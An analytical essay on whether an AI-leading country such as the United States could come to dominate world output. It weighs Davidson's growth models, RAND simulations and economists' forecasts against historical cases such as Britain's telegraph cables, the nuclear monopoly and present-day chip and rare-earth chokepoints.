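The United States would have less need to cut off anyone's services if its economy became so large that no other economy mattered. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output. He calls the essay speculative and tentative. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI.

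A country that outgrew the rest of the world might have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the world, even if it never used that ability. Military superiority is the obvious way to gain this advantage, but Davidson describes a way to gain it without aggression. The leading country would only have to invest its own output and choose what to trade. This would break no international norms, and other governments would have no attack to respond to.

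Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses, which is a large omission. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia, because Russia could destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. A richer America would dominate Russia only if it also used its wealth to develop a way to defeat those weapons.

### How a lead could widen

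An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one. If both keep doubling every 30 years, the American economy will still be about eight times as large in 2050 and in 2150.

Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, would change this pattern once robots could do the physical work. At present, a country can invest its output in more machines but not in more people. With AGI and robots, it could build workers as well, and use their output to build still more. Some of these workers would do research that made the rest more productive, so each doubling of the economy would take less time than the last. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

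The simplest model of this process sets an economy's growth rate equal to a constant, k, times its output. An economy that starts with output Y₀ then has Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years. The table uses invented numbers, with k at 0.001 a year and starting outputs of 60 for the leader and 40 for the rest of the world. At first the leader grows by 6 per cent a year and the rest by 4 per cent.

| Year | Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share |
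|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The leader gains three percentage points in the first five years and 17 in the last five. Its output would become infinite before year 17, so the equation must stop holding before then, as energy, materials or new ideas run short. The timing depends on k. If the leader started today at 2.5 per cent annual growth, it would take 24 years, until 2050, to reach 69 per cent.

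Davidson illustrates the effect another way in the notes to Forethought's newsletter edition of the essay. An economy 50 per cent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If both follow the same accelerating path 14 years apart, then once output doubles every two years, that gap is seven doublings and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

Under the same equation, a leader that starts with less than half of world output loses share if the other countries trade freely and grow as one economy. A leader with 40 per cent would fall to 31 per cent after ten years and 14 per cent after 15. But if the others were three separate economies with 20 per cent each that did not trade, the leader would grow fastest and have 54 per cent after 15 years. Because the others can trade with one another, Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of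 world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

### The comparison with industrial Britain

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson argues that its share could pass half, and cites the industrial revolution, during which he says Britain's share rose eightfold. He estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent.

Davidson multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying the country's 25 per cent share would give an impossible 200 per cent. The ratio is now 1 to 3, so an eightfold increase makes it 8 to 3, which gives the United States about 73 per cent of the total. The same calculation takes China from 20 per cent to two thirds. Davidson thinks China could lead if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, requires a massive industrial build-up.

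Davidson's arithmetic is sound, but his eightfold rise runs from 1500 to 1900, and much of it came before the industrial revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share of world output at 1.1 per cent in 1500, 2.9 per cent in 1700 and 9.0 per cent in 1870, so it rose only about threefold from 1700 to 1870. Maddison also adjusted for differences in prices between countries, whereas the figure of a quarter for the United States uses market exchange rates. On his measure, the United States had about 19 per cent in 2008.

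| British rise applied to the United States | Starting from 25% | Starting from 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (1500 to 1870) | 73% | 65% |
| 3.1-fold (1700 to 1870) | 51% | 42% |

A projection based on the period that includes the industrial revolution gives the United States roughly half of world output, which may or may not be enough. Britain never had much more than 9 per cent of world output, and it lost its lead as other countries industrialised. The United States had about 27 per cent on Maddison's measure in 1950, when Europe and Japan were still recovering from the war, and its share has fallen since.

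A group of countries could start from a stronger position. Davidson calculates that the United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output. The European Union accounts for about 15 percentage points of that share, so the group would lose its majority if the EU left. An American government that threatened to cut off its allies would risk that majority.

### Trade and foreign inputs

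No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself what ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, has learnt over decades. The American AI boom already relies on foreign goods. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that a surge in imports of chips and other AI-related goods held back American growth in the third quarter of 2026.

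Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could withstand the loss of trade. If trade stopped and every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a leader with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent. If its economy then doubled every year, or even every week, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get terms that let it pull ahead.

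This reply assumes that everyone would lose equally. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds while the rest of the world, which kept ASML and most other specialised suppliers, lost only one-third, their outputs would go from 60 and 40 to 20 and about 27. The leader would then have 43 per cent of the total and would fall behind in the same model. A leader that relied heavily on others would therefore have to replace its most important foreign suppliers before it could safely stop trading.

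### Whether other countries could copy the leader

Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries can copy the leader. Followers can study the leader's discoveries instead of having to make them themselves. Japan and China used existing technology to grow much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. In AI, DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson argues that OpenAI made o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how extra computing power improved its answers. A country can also train its own model on a foreign model's answers, or take apart any chip or robot it can buy.

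In the illustrative model, copying means each side's growth also depends on the other's output. If every idea spread immediately, growth on both sides would depend on their combined output of 100, so both would start at 10 per cent a year and the leader would stay at 60 per cent of the total. If each side got half the benefit of the other's output, the leader would start at 8 per cent and the rest at 7 per cent, so the leader would pull away much more slowly than without copying.

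Selling AI abroad would help spread the gains. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better robots. A single American company with a monopoly might keep most of the profit, but if several companies competed, German firms might keep most of it. In both cases the robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there.

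Followers would have to copy quickly, however. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House report, cites a Microsoft study that found models from seven countries among the top 200. The last of the seven, Israel, was 11 months behind the United States. At 3 per cent growth, an economy 11 months behind the leader on the same path has about 97 per cent of the leader's output. If output doubled every two years, it would have 73 per cent, and if output doubled every month, less than 0.05 per cent. At that speed, human engineers who needed months to understand a new machine would be copying something obsolete. Followers could keep up better if they had AI nearly as good as the leader's, so their prospects would depend mainly on access to AI.

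To stop the copying, the American government would have to ban profitable sales by American companies. The country would give up income now for a larger share of world output later, and Chinese companies might take the customers it turned away. Many Americans would also object to shutting out other democracies. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led group that extends today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian states. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government and block trade.

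A group of countries might hesitate to outgrow the rest of the world for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a group of countries together, and that a single country's government could use the law to prevent a similar split within the country.

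Outgrowing other countries therefore requires nearly the opposite policy from making them dependent. The American AI Exports Program aims to put American technology into as many countries as possible, while Davidson's route requires Washington to withhold the most valuable technology. Renting out models while keeping their weights at home would partly reconcile the two, but customers could still use the models to design their own products, and their economies would grow too.

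### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument is that a country could get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

Claiming resources in space would not necessarily increase the leader's share of the world economy. If every country claimed them in proportion to its output, a country with 60 per cent of the world economy would get 60 per cent of them. It would get more only if arriving first let it keep others out, and Davidson leaves that question open. He is more confident that space could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90 per cent of world output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and the others would catch up technologically. If it had taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by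 then, it would keep its economic advantage.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, so a country that took most of the solar system might no longer be following international norms. Industry on that scale also seems very unlikely by 2050 unless growth accelerates enormously first, and the leader might then already dominate on Earth.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. He estimates the world's stock of factories, machines and other productive capital at $400 trillion. To exceed that during a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, a company that started with $1 trillion of such capital would have to double it every month, reaching $512 trillion. He thinks this is possible but unlikely. He had estimated that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, though he later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible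 if the AI had first improved itself.

### RAND's growth simulation

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate how much AI would raise growth, which Davidson does not. Sytsma simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers and researchers. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace them and multiply as computing power gets cheaper. The labour available for production then includes both human workers and AI agents, with each agent counting as one to ten people.

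Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Agent World grew by an average of 5.8 per cent a year and Tool World by 2.0 per cent, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. A few simulations with explosive growth raised that average, and the median gap was 2.6 points. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of all simulations. The result depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power could run, followed by how much of its output the economy invested in that computing power.

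The simulations offer some support for accelerating growth, but only when AI agents make up nearly all researchers. Agents improved growth only slightly when they made up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they made up at least 90 per cent, the advantage over Tool World reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Even then, productivity growth fell at first because, in the model, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. It recovered only after about 2040, once there were enough AI researchers to offset this.

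The 3.8 points compare two futures for one economy, so they are not a forecast of how much faster the United States would grow than other countries. The model leaves out trade, copying and rival states. It also assumes that the AI agents are safe and that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other roles.

Still, if such a gap opened between countries, with the United States growing at 5.8 per cent a year and everyone else at 2.0 per cent, the American share of world output would rise from 25 per cent to about 41 per cent by 2045. Sytsma also reports that output in 2045 is on average about 3.6 times as high in Agent World as in Tool World, though the simulations with explosive growth raise that average. If American output rose that much relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 55 per cent. So even if the rest of the world had only AI tools for 20 years, the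 United States would produce more than half of world output only if growth came close to the more extreme results.

### Whether growth is accelerating

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, and investment in information-processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

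But this boost comes from building and equipping data centres. Davidson's argument requires AI to make the whole economy more productive, so that it can pay for ever more AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and other economists at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, found little sign of this. They judged that AI's effect on productivity was still small and that the recent improvement probably had earlier causes. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists did most of this analysis in June, so it may miss later gains.

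Small gains from AI so far are weak evidence against large ones later. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. It lists studies whose estimates of AI's eventual effect range from about 1 per cent of GDP to more than 45 per cent. The council thinks the investment boom seems to rule out the lowest estimates, but those studies mostly estimate AI's effect on productivity, and spending on data centres does not show how large that effect will be.

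Economists mostly expect AI to have a modest effect on growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, who typically expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to very rapid AI progress, in which by 2030 AI could run companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks. Even in that case, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent. They pointed to shortages of energy and chips, the slow pace at which businesses change, and the fact that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 per cent.

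The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced so much since then that a 14 per cent chance of rapid progress now looks low. A higher chance would not raise the economists' growth forecasts by much, though, because they expected growth to accelerate only a little even if AI progressed rapidly. They could be wrong about that, since no economy has ever had machines that could replace nearly all its workers.

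If the United States grew at 3.5 per cent a year and the rest of the world at 2.5 per cent, its share of world output would rise from 25 per cent to about 30 per cent by 2050. To reach half by then, it would have to grow at about 7.3 per cent a year. That is slightly above 7 per cent, the top of the range economists considered likely for growth in 2050 even with very rapid AI progress.

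## The historical analogies and how well they hold

Predictions about AI and world power often rest on comparisons with earlier technologies. The closest is Britain's undersea telegraph cables, because Britain gained power from a service that other countries paid to use. Writers also compare AI with steam engines, silver, oil and battleships, but these cases are less useful for judging what a supplier of AI could make its customers do.

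### Britain's telegraph cables

In 1900, every telegram that crossed an ocean went through a copper cable on the seabed, and British companies owned most of these cables. Aashish Reddy considers this network a close analogue for AI. Cables were expensive to lay, and once one network reached most of the world, everyone had a reason to use it. Britain also controlled scarce things that a rival network needed, such as landing places and repair ships. It could impose its rules through routes, prices and censorship, without needing treaties.

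Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also cite telegraph cables. In the translation Huxiu published, they argue that Britain owed its nineteenth-century power mainly to these and other channels the world economy relied on, including coaling stations, the Suez Canal and London's banks. They think its factories and much of its territory mattered less.

Private companies laid most of the undersea telegraph cables to serve merchants, shipowners and newspapers. In 1896 British companies owned 24 of the world's 30 cable-laying ships. They also controlled the supply of gutta-percha, a rubbery tree sap that kept seawater away from the cables' copper wires.

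The British government wanted a cable route around the world that came ashore only on British territory, which mapmakers coloured red. The Pacific section was missing. Britain annexed Fanning Island in 1888 as a site for a relay station, then shared the cost of a Pacific cable, about £2 million, with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The All-Red Line opened on 31 October 1902. The network had so many spare routes that an enemy would have needed to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and five to isolate South Africa, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford.

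Estimates of Britain's share of the cables vary, as do estimates of America's share of AI compute. Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable* reports that British firms had 56.2 per cent of the network in 1908, American firms 19.5 per cent and French firms 9.4 per cent. Ahvenainen puts the British or British-owned share at about 80 per cent until the First World War. The higher figure may include foreign companies under British control. For instance, the largest British group controlled the American company that owned a cable across the Pacific. American firms ran the busiest cables, those across the Atlantic, so Britain's share would be smaller if measured by traffic than by length.

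Where a cable came ashore mattered more politically than who owned it. *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (Tworek, 2016) explains that British officials did not control the cable companies, many of which were partly American, but could refuse permission to land a cable. In the late 1890s they refused a German-American cable after ten years of negotiations. Headrick and the historian Pascal Griset concluded that Britain mainly wanted to stop the Azores from becoming a rival hub. Germany ran the cable through the Azores anyway, and it opened in 1900. By then Britain was censoring foreign telegrams because of the Boer War in South Africa, and this censorship alarmed both Germany and France.

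On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, the cable ship *Alert* began cutting German cables in the English Channel. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* reports that Germany lost almost all its telegraph links abroad within hours. British censors were already stationed in cable offices from Malta to Singapore. They handled 50,000 messages a day in Britain alone and 80 million over the whole war.

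Cutting the cables also helped Britain spy on Germany. *Zimmerman Telegram* (Cox, 2016) traces the plan to cut them to 1911 and describes its aim as forcing German messages onto wireless and other routes. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico part of the United States in return for an alliance. His telegram travelled over an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain, and British codebreakers read it. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

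This is one place where the comparison with AI fails. Germany still had to send messages abroad, and the British could listen in on every route it had left. A country that lost access to American AI models could run open-weight ones on its own machines, where American agencies would see less than before.

### The rivals' own cables and radio

France and Germany tried to build their own cable networks around 1900. Headrick considers the effort hopeless because cables were expensive and British ships could cut them in a war. The Allies captured about 20,000 nautical miles of German cable during the First World War, according to an old encyclopaedia article on StudyLight. They connected one of Germany's two Atlantic lines to Canada and the other to France.

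Radio offered Germany a way around the cables. In 1903 the German government encouraged two electrical companies to found a joint wireless firm, Telefunken. Government contracts supplied 70 to 80 per cent of its early revenue. By 1906 Telefunken was building a huge station near Berlin to reach North America and Germany's African colonies. The British destroyed German colonial stations soon after the war began, including the one on the Pacific island of Yap by October 1914 and those in South West Africa by early 1915, according to the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online.

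From 1916 Germany planned large stations in neutral countries instead, in Mexico, South America, China and the Dutch East Indies. In China it worked through a Danish businessman, Sophus Larsen, whose contract hid the German money. The Chinese government suspected this and demanded proof that he had £500,000. Larsen could not contact his backers safely because his letters and telegrams had to cross enemy territory. In 1918 he transferred the contract to a Japanese firm to keep it from a British one.

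Tworek finds that German officials greatly overestimated the British government's control over the cable companies, but this belief was enough to make them pay for radio. The unproven rumour of a kill switch in the F-35 likewise gives governments a reason to look for other aircraft. A supplier can therefore lose customers because of what they think its government might do, even if that government has no such plan.

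After the war France also invested heavily in radio to bypass British cables. The British government was short of money and already had its cables, so it hesitated to invest in radio. By 1923 the United States had 3,400 kilowatts of long-distance radio stations, France had 3,150, the whole British Empire had 700, and defeated Germany had 600.

These stations used long radio waves, which needed enormous antennas and a lot of electricity. In 1924 Guglielmo Marconi, whose company was British, showed that short waves could carry messages from England to Australia. A shortwave transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station with the same range and used a fiftieth of the electricity. A radio telegram to Australia cost four pence a word, a twelfth of the price by cable. Within six months of opening, the British Post Office's shortwave service took 65 per cent of the cable traffic to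 India and Australia. The largest cable company announced that it would close.

The British government wanted to keep its telegraph cables because outsiders could not easily listen to them, so it merged the country's cable and radio companies so that revenue from radio could pay for the cables. Britain lost its hold over other countries' messages, but its own cable messages stayed secret in the Second World War, while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic.

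The timing gives the AI scenario some support. About 27 years passed between Britain's cable censorship in the Boer War and the spread of cheap shortwave radio, and its rivals spent most of that time looking for alternatives. A similar delay starting in 2026 would last beyond 2050. But radio engineers had to invent a substitute for the cables, whereas Chinese open-weight models can already substitute for American ones. Chips are a better match for the cables, because a rival needs many years and a lot of money to make its own.

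The telegraph case is also weaker evidence about deep dependence. Only about 3 per cent of the world's people could afford to send a telegram overseas, and hospitals did not need telegrams to treat patients. Britain used its control of the cables mostly in wartime, to isolate enemies and read their messages. This offers little evidence that a state could win concessions from friendly countries in peacetime, as the scenario requires.

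### Industrial leadership

The ANI report in Lokmat Times compares AI with the industrial revolution. It begins with India, which had about 22.6 per cent of world income in 1700, according to Maddison. Britain then became the first modern superpower through mechanised manufacturing. The United States overtook it with electricity and mass production, and later led in software and the internet. ANI suggests from this pattern that the United States could lead until 2050.

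Maddison later raised his estimate for India slightly. His later figures, rounded here, give these shares of world output:

| Year | India | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 24% | 22% | 3% | under 1% |
| 1820 | 16% | 33% | 5% | 2% |
| 1870 | 12% | 17% | 9% | 9% |
| 1913 | 8% | 9% | 8% | 19% |

The table supports the claim that technology can change which countries are powerful, but also shows that a large economy may bring little power. India's economy was about eight times the size of Britain's in 1700, yet a British trading company began to conquer the country half a century later. China had a third of world output in 1820 but lost a war to Britain in 1842. India and China had large economies mainly because they had many people. Britain produced more per person, which left it more to spend on ships and guns.

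Britain did not keep its technological lead either. By 1870 the American economy was about as large as the British one, partly because Americans had adopted and improved British machines. ANI's own history is a series of leaders losing their position, so it is poor evidence that the present leader will keep its lead until 2050.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains the same events differently in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the important technologies are those that almost every industry can use, such as machine tools, electricity and computers. A country gains most from them if its ordinary firms adopt them widely, which requires many people with adequate engineering skills more than a few brilliant inventors. Many other accounts assume that a country rises by inventing a new technology and dominating the industry that sells it.

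Ding tests this on three cases. In the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair machines. In the second, Germany led in chemicals and scientific research, while the United States spread standardised machine production through more of its economy. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips by the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to American firms' wider use of computers.

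If Ding is right, a lead of several months in frontier models matters less than how many firms and hospitals use AI well. Most American firms were still using it lightly or not at all in 2026, so the contest over adoption is still undecided. A foreign country that used American AI in every hospital and factory would be richer and better able to build alternatives, but it would also lose more if Washington cut it off.

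Ding's theory may fit AI less well than it fits earlier machines. Electrifying factories took decades because it required new wiring, new buildings and trained engineers. Firms can rent AI over the internet, and coding agents can do some of the work of installing it. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, inventing first could also bring a larger reward than it did in Ding's cases.

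### Aqueducts, silver, oil and the *Dreadnought*

Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt cite much older examples of infrastructure that supported centuries of dominance: Rome's aqueducts and China's canals and flood defences. The editors of the Chinese translation add Roman roads and the canal that brought grain from southern China to the northern capital. They argue that people who rely on the centre's infrastructure find it hard to break away, and they apply this to AI. But armies created these empires, and infrastructure then helped to hold them together. Rome generally conquered a province before it built aqueducts there, and the canals mostly served a state's own subjects.

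According to Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), the essay also compares frontier AI with the silver that sustained Habsburg Spain and the oil that shaped the "American century". Each made its owner rich and gave it influence over others. But Spain had to spend its silver to benefit from it, and much of the metal ended up with foreign bankers and suppliers. Despite the silver, Philip II defaulted on his debts four times. A company that rents out an AI model keeps the model, so in this respect AI is a better source of lasting power than silver was.

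Oil is the better comparison for a cut-off. In 1941 the United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. Washington stopped the supply that summer, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and wanted Japan to withdraw from China as well. Japan had no quick substitute, so by the bargaining rule for cloud services it should have given in, but it attacked Pearl Harbor and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The case is extreme, but it suggests that threatening something a country cannot live without may provoke a war when its leaders will not accept the demand.

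Huxiu's translation uses the *Dreadnought*, a battleship the Royal Navy launched in 1906, to show how a leader can undermine itself. Its steam turbines and armament of only big guns made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany no longer had to match a fleet that Britain had spent decades building. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it began paying old-age pensions.

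An American AI company could similarly weaken its own country's lead. If it found a way to train excellent models with far fewer chips, the data centres the United States has already built would be less of an advantage, and poorer countries could compete. The naval case is weaker than the essay implies, though. Britain outbuilt Germany and still had the larger fleet in 1914. The United States and Japan were already working on similar ships, so Britain would probably have lost its old advantage even if it had waited. Marconi's shortwave radio is a stronger example, because it destroyed the value of Britain's cables within a few years.

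### Whether a great power can afford everything

The same essay argues that empires more often exhaust themselves than fall to a rival. After 1945 Britain sold imperial assets because it had large debts from two world wars and had promised its citizens a welfare state. The translation's editors put Britain's government debt at about 249 per cent of GDP in 1945. They also attribute to the essay a "trilemma" in which a great power can afford two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. They note that in 2024 the US government spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion spent on defence.

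The economist Andrew Watt objects that the essay confuses money with real resources. A government can always pay debts in a currency it issues, so such debts do not crush it as foreign debts might. Watt still considers American and Chinese debt a concern, but one that sensible policy can correct.

Britain's experience mostly supports Watt. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain owed roughly 200 per cent of its GDP, but it then led the world for most of a century. Its worst crises after 1945 came from a shortage of dollars, which it could not print. In 1947, as the terms of an American loan required, it let holders of pounds exchange them for dollars, but it had to stop after five weeks because its reserves were draining away. When British troops landed at the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States refused to support the pound until they left, and Britain withdrew them.

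Suez is better evidence for the scenario than the trilemma is. The United States made Britain, its ally, abandon a military operation by withholding financial help. Britain had little time and no other lender of that size, and it could survive giving in. The United States has no comparable weakness today, because it borrows in its own currency, which other countries hold as reserves.

Real resources are still limited, since an electrician wiring a data centre cannot wire a hospital at the same time. But the United States is committing a much smaller share of its output than wartime Britain, which devoted about half to the war. American defence takes about 3 per cent of GDP, and the biggest technology companies' computing clusters take about 2 per cent, most of it private money. In the 1960s the United States paid for a moon landing, worldwide alliances, a war in Vietnam and new health insurance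 for the old and the poor. Inflation rose, and in 1971 the country stopped exchanging dollars for gold, but it remained the strongest power. The trilemma is therefore best understood as political pressure, because voters may refuse higher taxes or lower benefits long before the country runs out of workers and materials.

### Monopolies that failed

Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by law. From 1718 it punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and from 1774 it banned exports of textile machinery. Skilled workers took the knowledge abroad anyway. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines largely from memory. Another Englishman, William Cockerill, was building textile machines in Belgium by 1799. Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers' emigration in 1824, began to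 license some machinery exports soon afterwards and dropped the remaining controls in 1843.

These laws closely resemble modern export controls. The comparison holds well for AI models, which rivals can also learn to copy, but less well for chips. Slater could memorise the design of a spinning machine, but no engineer could remember enough to reproduce the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, and building those machines depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. Controls on them have so far kept Chinese chipmakers well behind TSMC.

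The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. General Leslie Groves, who ran that project, had expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years.

The American nuclear monopoly also brought less obedience than Washington might have hoped. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in June Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting at the transport planes, but it did not prevent the blockade. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and a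 threat to destroy Moscow over access to West Berlin was hard to believe.

A supplier of AI can make milder threats than a nuclear power can, such as raising a price, delaying an update or withdrawing one model, and other countries are more likely to believe them. The speed with which the Soviet Union copied the first bomb is also a poor guide to AI, because the bomb stayed useful for decades, while a copy of today's best AI model may be out of date within a year. The nuclear comparison holds better for many everyday tasks in a hospital, for example, because a copied model can still be good enough for them after better models appear.

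### How the cases were selected

Writers can reach very different conclusions by choosing different historical cases, as Ferguson did in 2026. In June, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compared AI with the nuclear arms race and the trade in illegal drugs around 1960, and argued for arms control between the United States and China. In October, with Klaassen and Schmidt, he chose empires and concluded that the contest may depend on who can pay for it. The two conclusions are compatible, but neither follows from history alone, because a writer who starts with the nuclear arms race will look for treaties, while one who starts with empires will look for debt and overstretch.

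Britain's rise alone can support several lessons. ANI attributes it to mechanised factories, Ding to the mechanics who spread machinery through the economy, and Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt to cables, canals and banks. All of these probably helped, but an American government that followed ANI would concentrate on inventing first, while one that followed Ding would spend more on training engineers.

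Most of the cases also come from countries that became powerful, which makes control of a key resource look more useful than it usually is. In the late nineteenth century Brazil produced nearly all the world's rubber and Chile produced most of the nitrate used in fertilisers and explosives, but neither could dictate to other countries. An English traveller took rubber seeds out of Brazil in 1876, and plantations in Asia eventually undercut Brazilian rubber. German chemists learnt to make nitrate from air, which kept Germany supplied when Britain's blockade cut it off from Chile in 1914. A fair test would start with every country that controlled a vital good or network, then count how many gained lasting power over their customers. Ding comes closer to this than the others by including Japan, which led in important industries but did not become the leading power.

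Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt also give a reason to doubt that their cases can predict how long an American lead would last. They say that the rise and decline of an empire, which once took a century or more, now happens at the speed of machines. If so, Britain's decades of control over the cables are no reason to expect an AI lead to last as long.

Headrick, writing in the 1990s about satellites and fibre-optic cables, thought history offered two possible futures. Existing technologies could gradually improve, or an invention could make them obsolete, and he did not think anyone could tell which would happen. Shortwave radio, which Marconi demonstrated in 1924, was such an invention. In 1923 a careful observer would have expected the countries with the largest long-wave stations to lead the world's communications.

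## What works against a single dominant state

Britain lost its hold over other countries' telegrams when shortwave radio gave them a cheap way around its cables. Countries that depend on American AI can limit American power without a similar invention. China and several American allies make things that the United States cannot easily replace. China also offers rival AI models, and many governments are spending to rely less on American companies. The American AI build-up could also slow if it runs short of electricity or lenders.

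### What the United States needs from its allies

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. These machines project a circuit's pattern onto a silicon disc coated with a light-sensitive chemical. They use extreme ultraviolet light because its short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, can print finer lines than longer wavelengths can. A laser produces this light by striking droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes.

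ASML's machines pass two of Fishman's tests for a chokepoint, because ASML has the whole market and its customers have no substitute. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. The machines fail his third test when the target is the United States, because ASML builds the light source in San Diego and Washington could stop production in return. In practice, the pressure has come from the United States, at whose urging the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to license these machines for China.

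American companies would soon run out of new AI chips without Taiwan's factories and South Korea's memory, but both governments rely on the United States for their defence. A threat from either to stop deliveries would therefore be hard to believe, though both can bargain over tariffs and investment. War is the greater danger, because a Chinese blockade could stop Taiwan's supply whatever its government wanted. TSMC has made some advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, but it keeps its newest production methods in Taiwan.

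China does not need American protection, so it can use its position more freely. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China. Carmakers in several countries ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

### China's rare earth controls

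Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Most are not especially scarce, but separating them takes hundreds of rounds of chemical extraction, which is costly and polluting. Small amounts of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium help magnets keep their strength when hot. These magnets go into electric cars, missiles, the F-35 and data-centre hard drives. China mines 70 per cent of the world's rare earths, refines 90 per cent and makes 93 per cent of the magnets, as Evenett reports in *Divide and Rule* (2026).

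In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were 73.4 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). Some manufacturers had only about a week's stock. Suzuki stopped making one car model in Japan, Indian carmakers cut output, and the United States soon negotiated a 90-day truce.

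China announced much broader rules on 9 October. A foreign company would have needed Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the magnet's value, or if the company had used Chinese technology to make it. The United States applies its chip controls abroad in much the same way. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent, but three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping near Busan, in South Korea, and they agreed to another truce. China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States agreed to wait a year before extending its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, which would have added thousands of Chinese companies.

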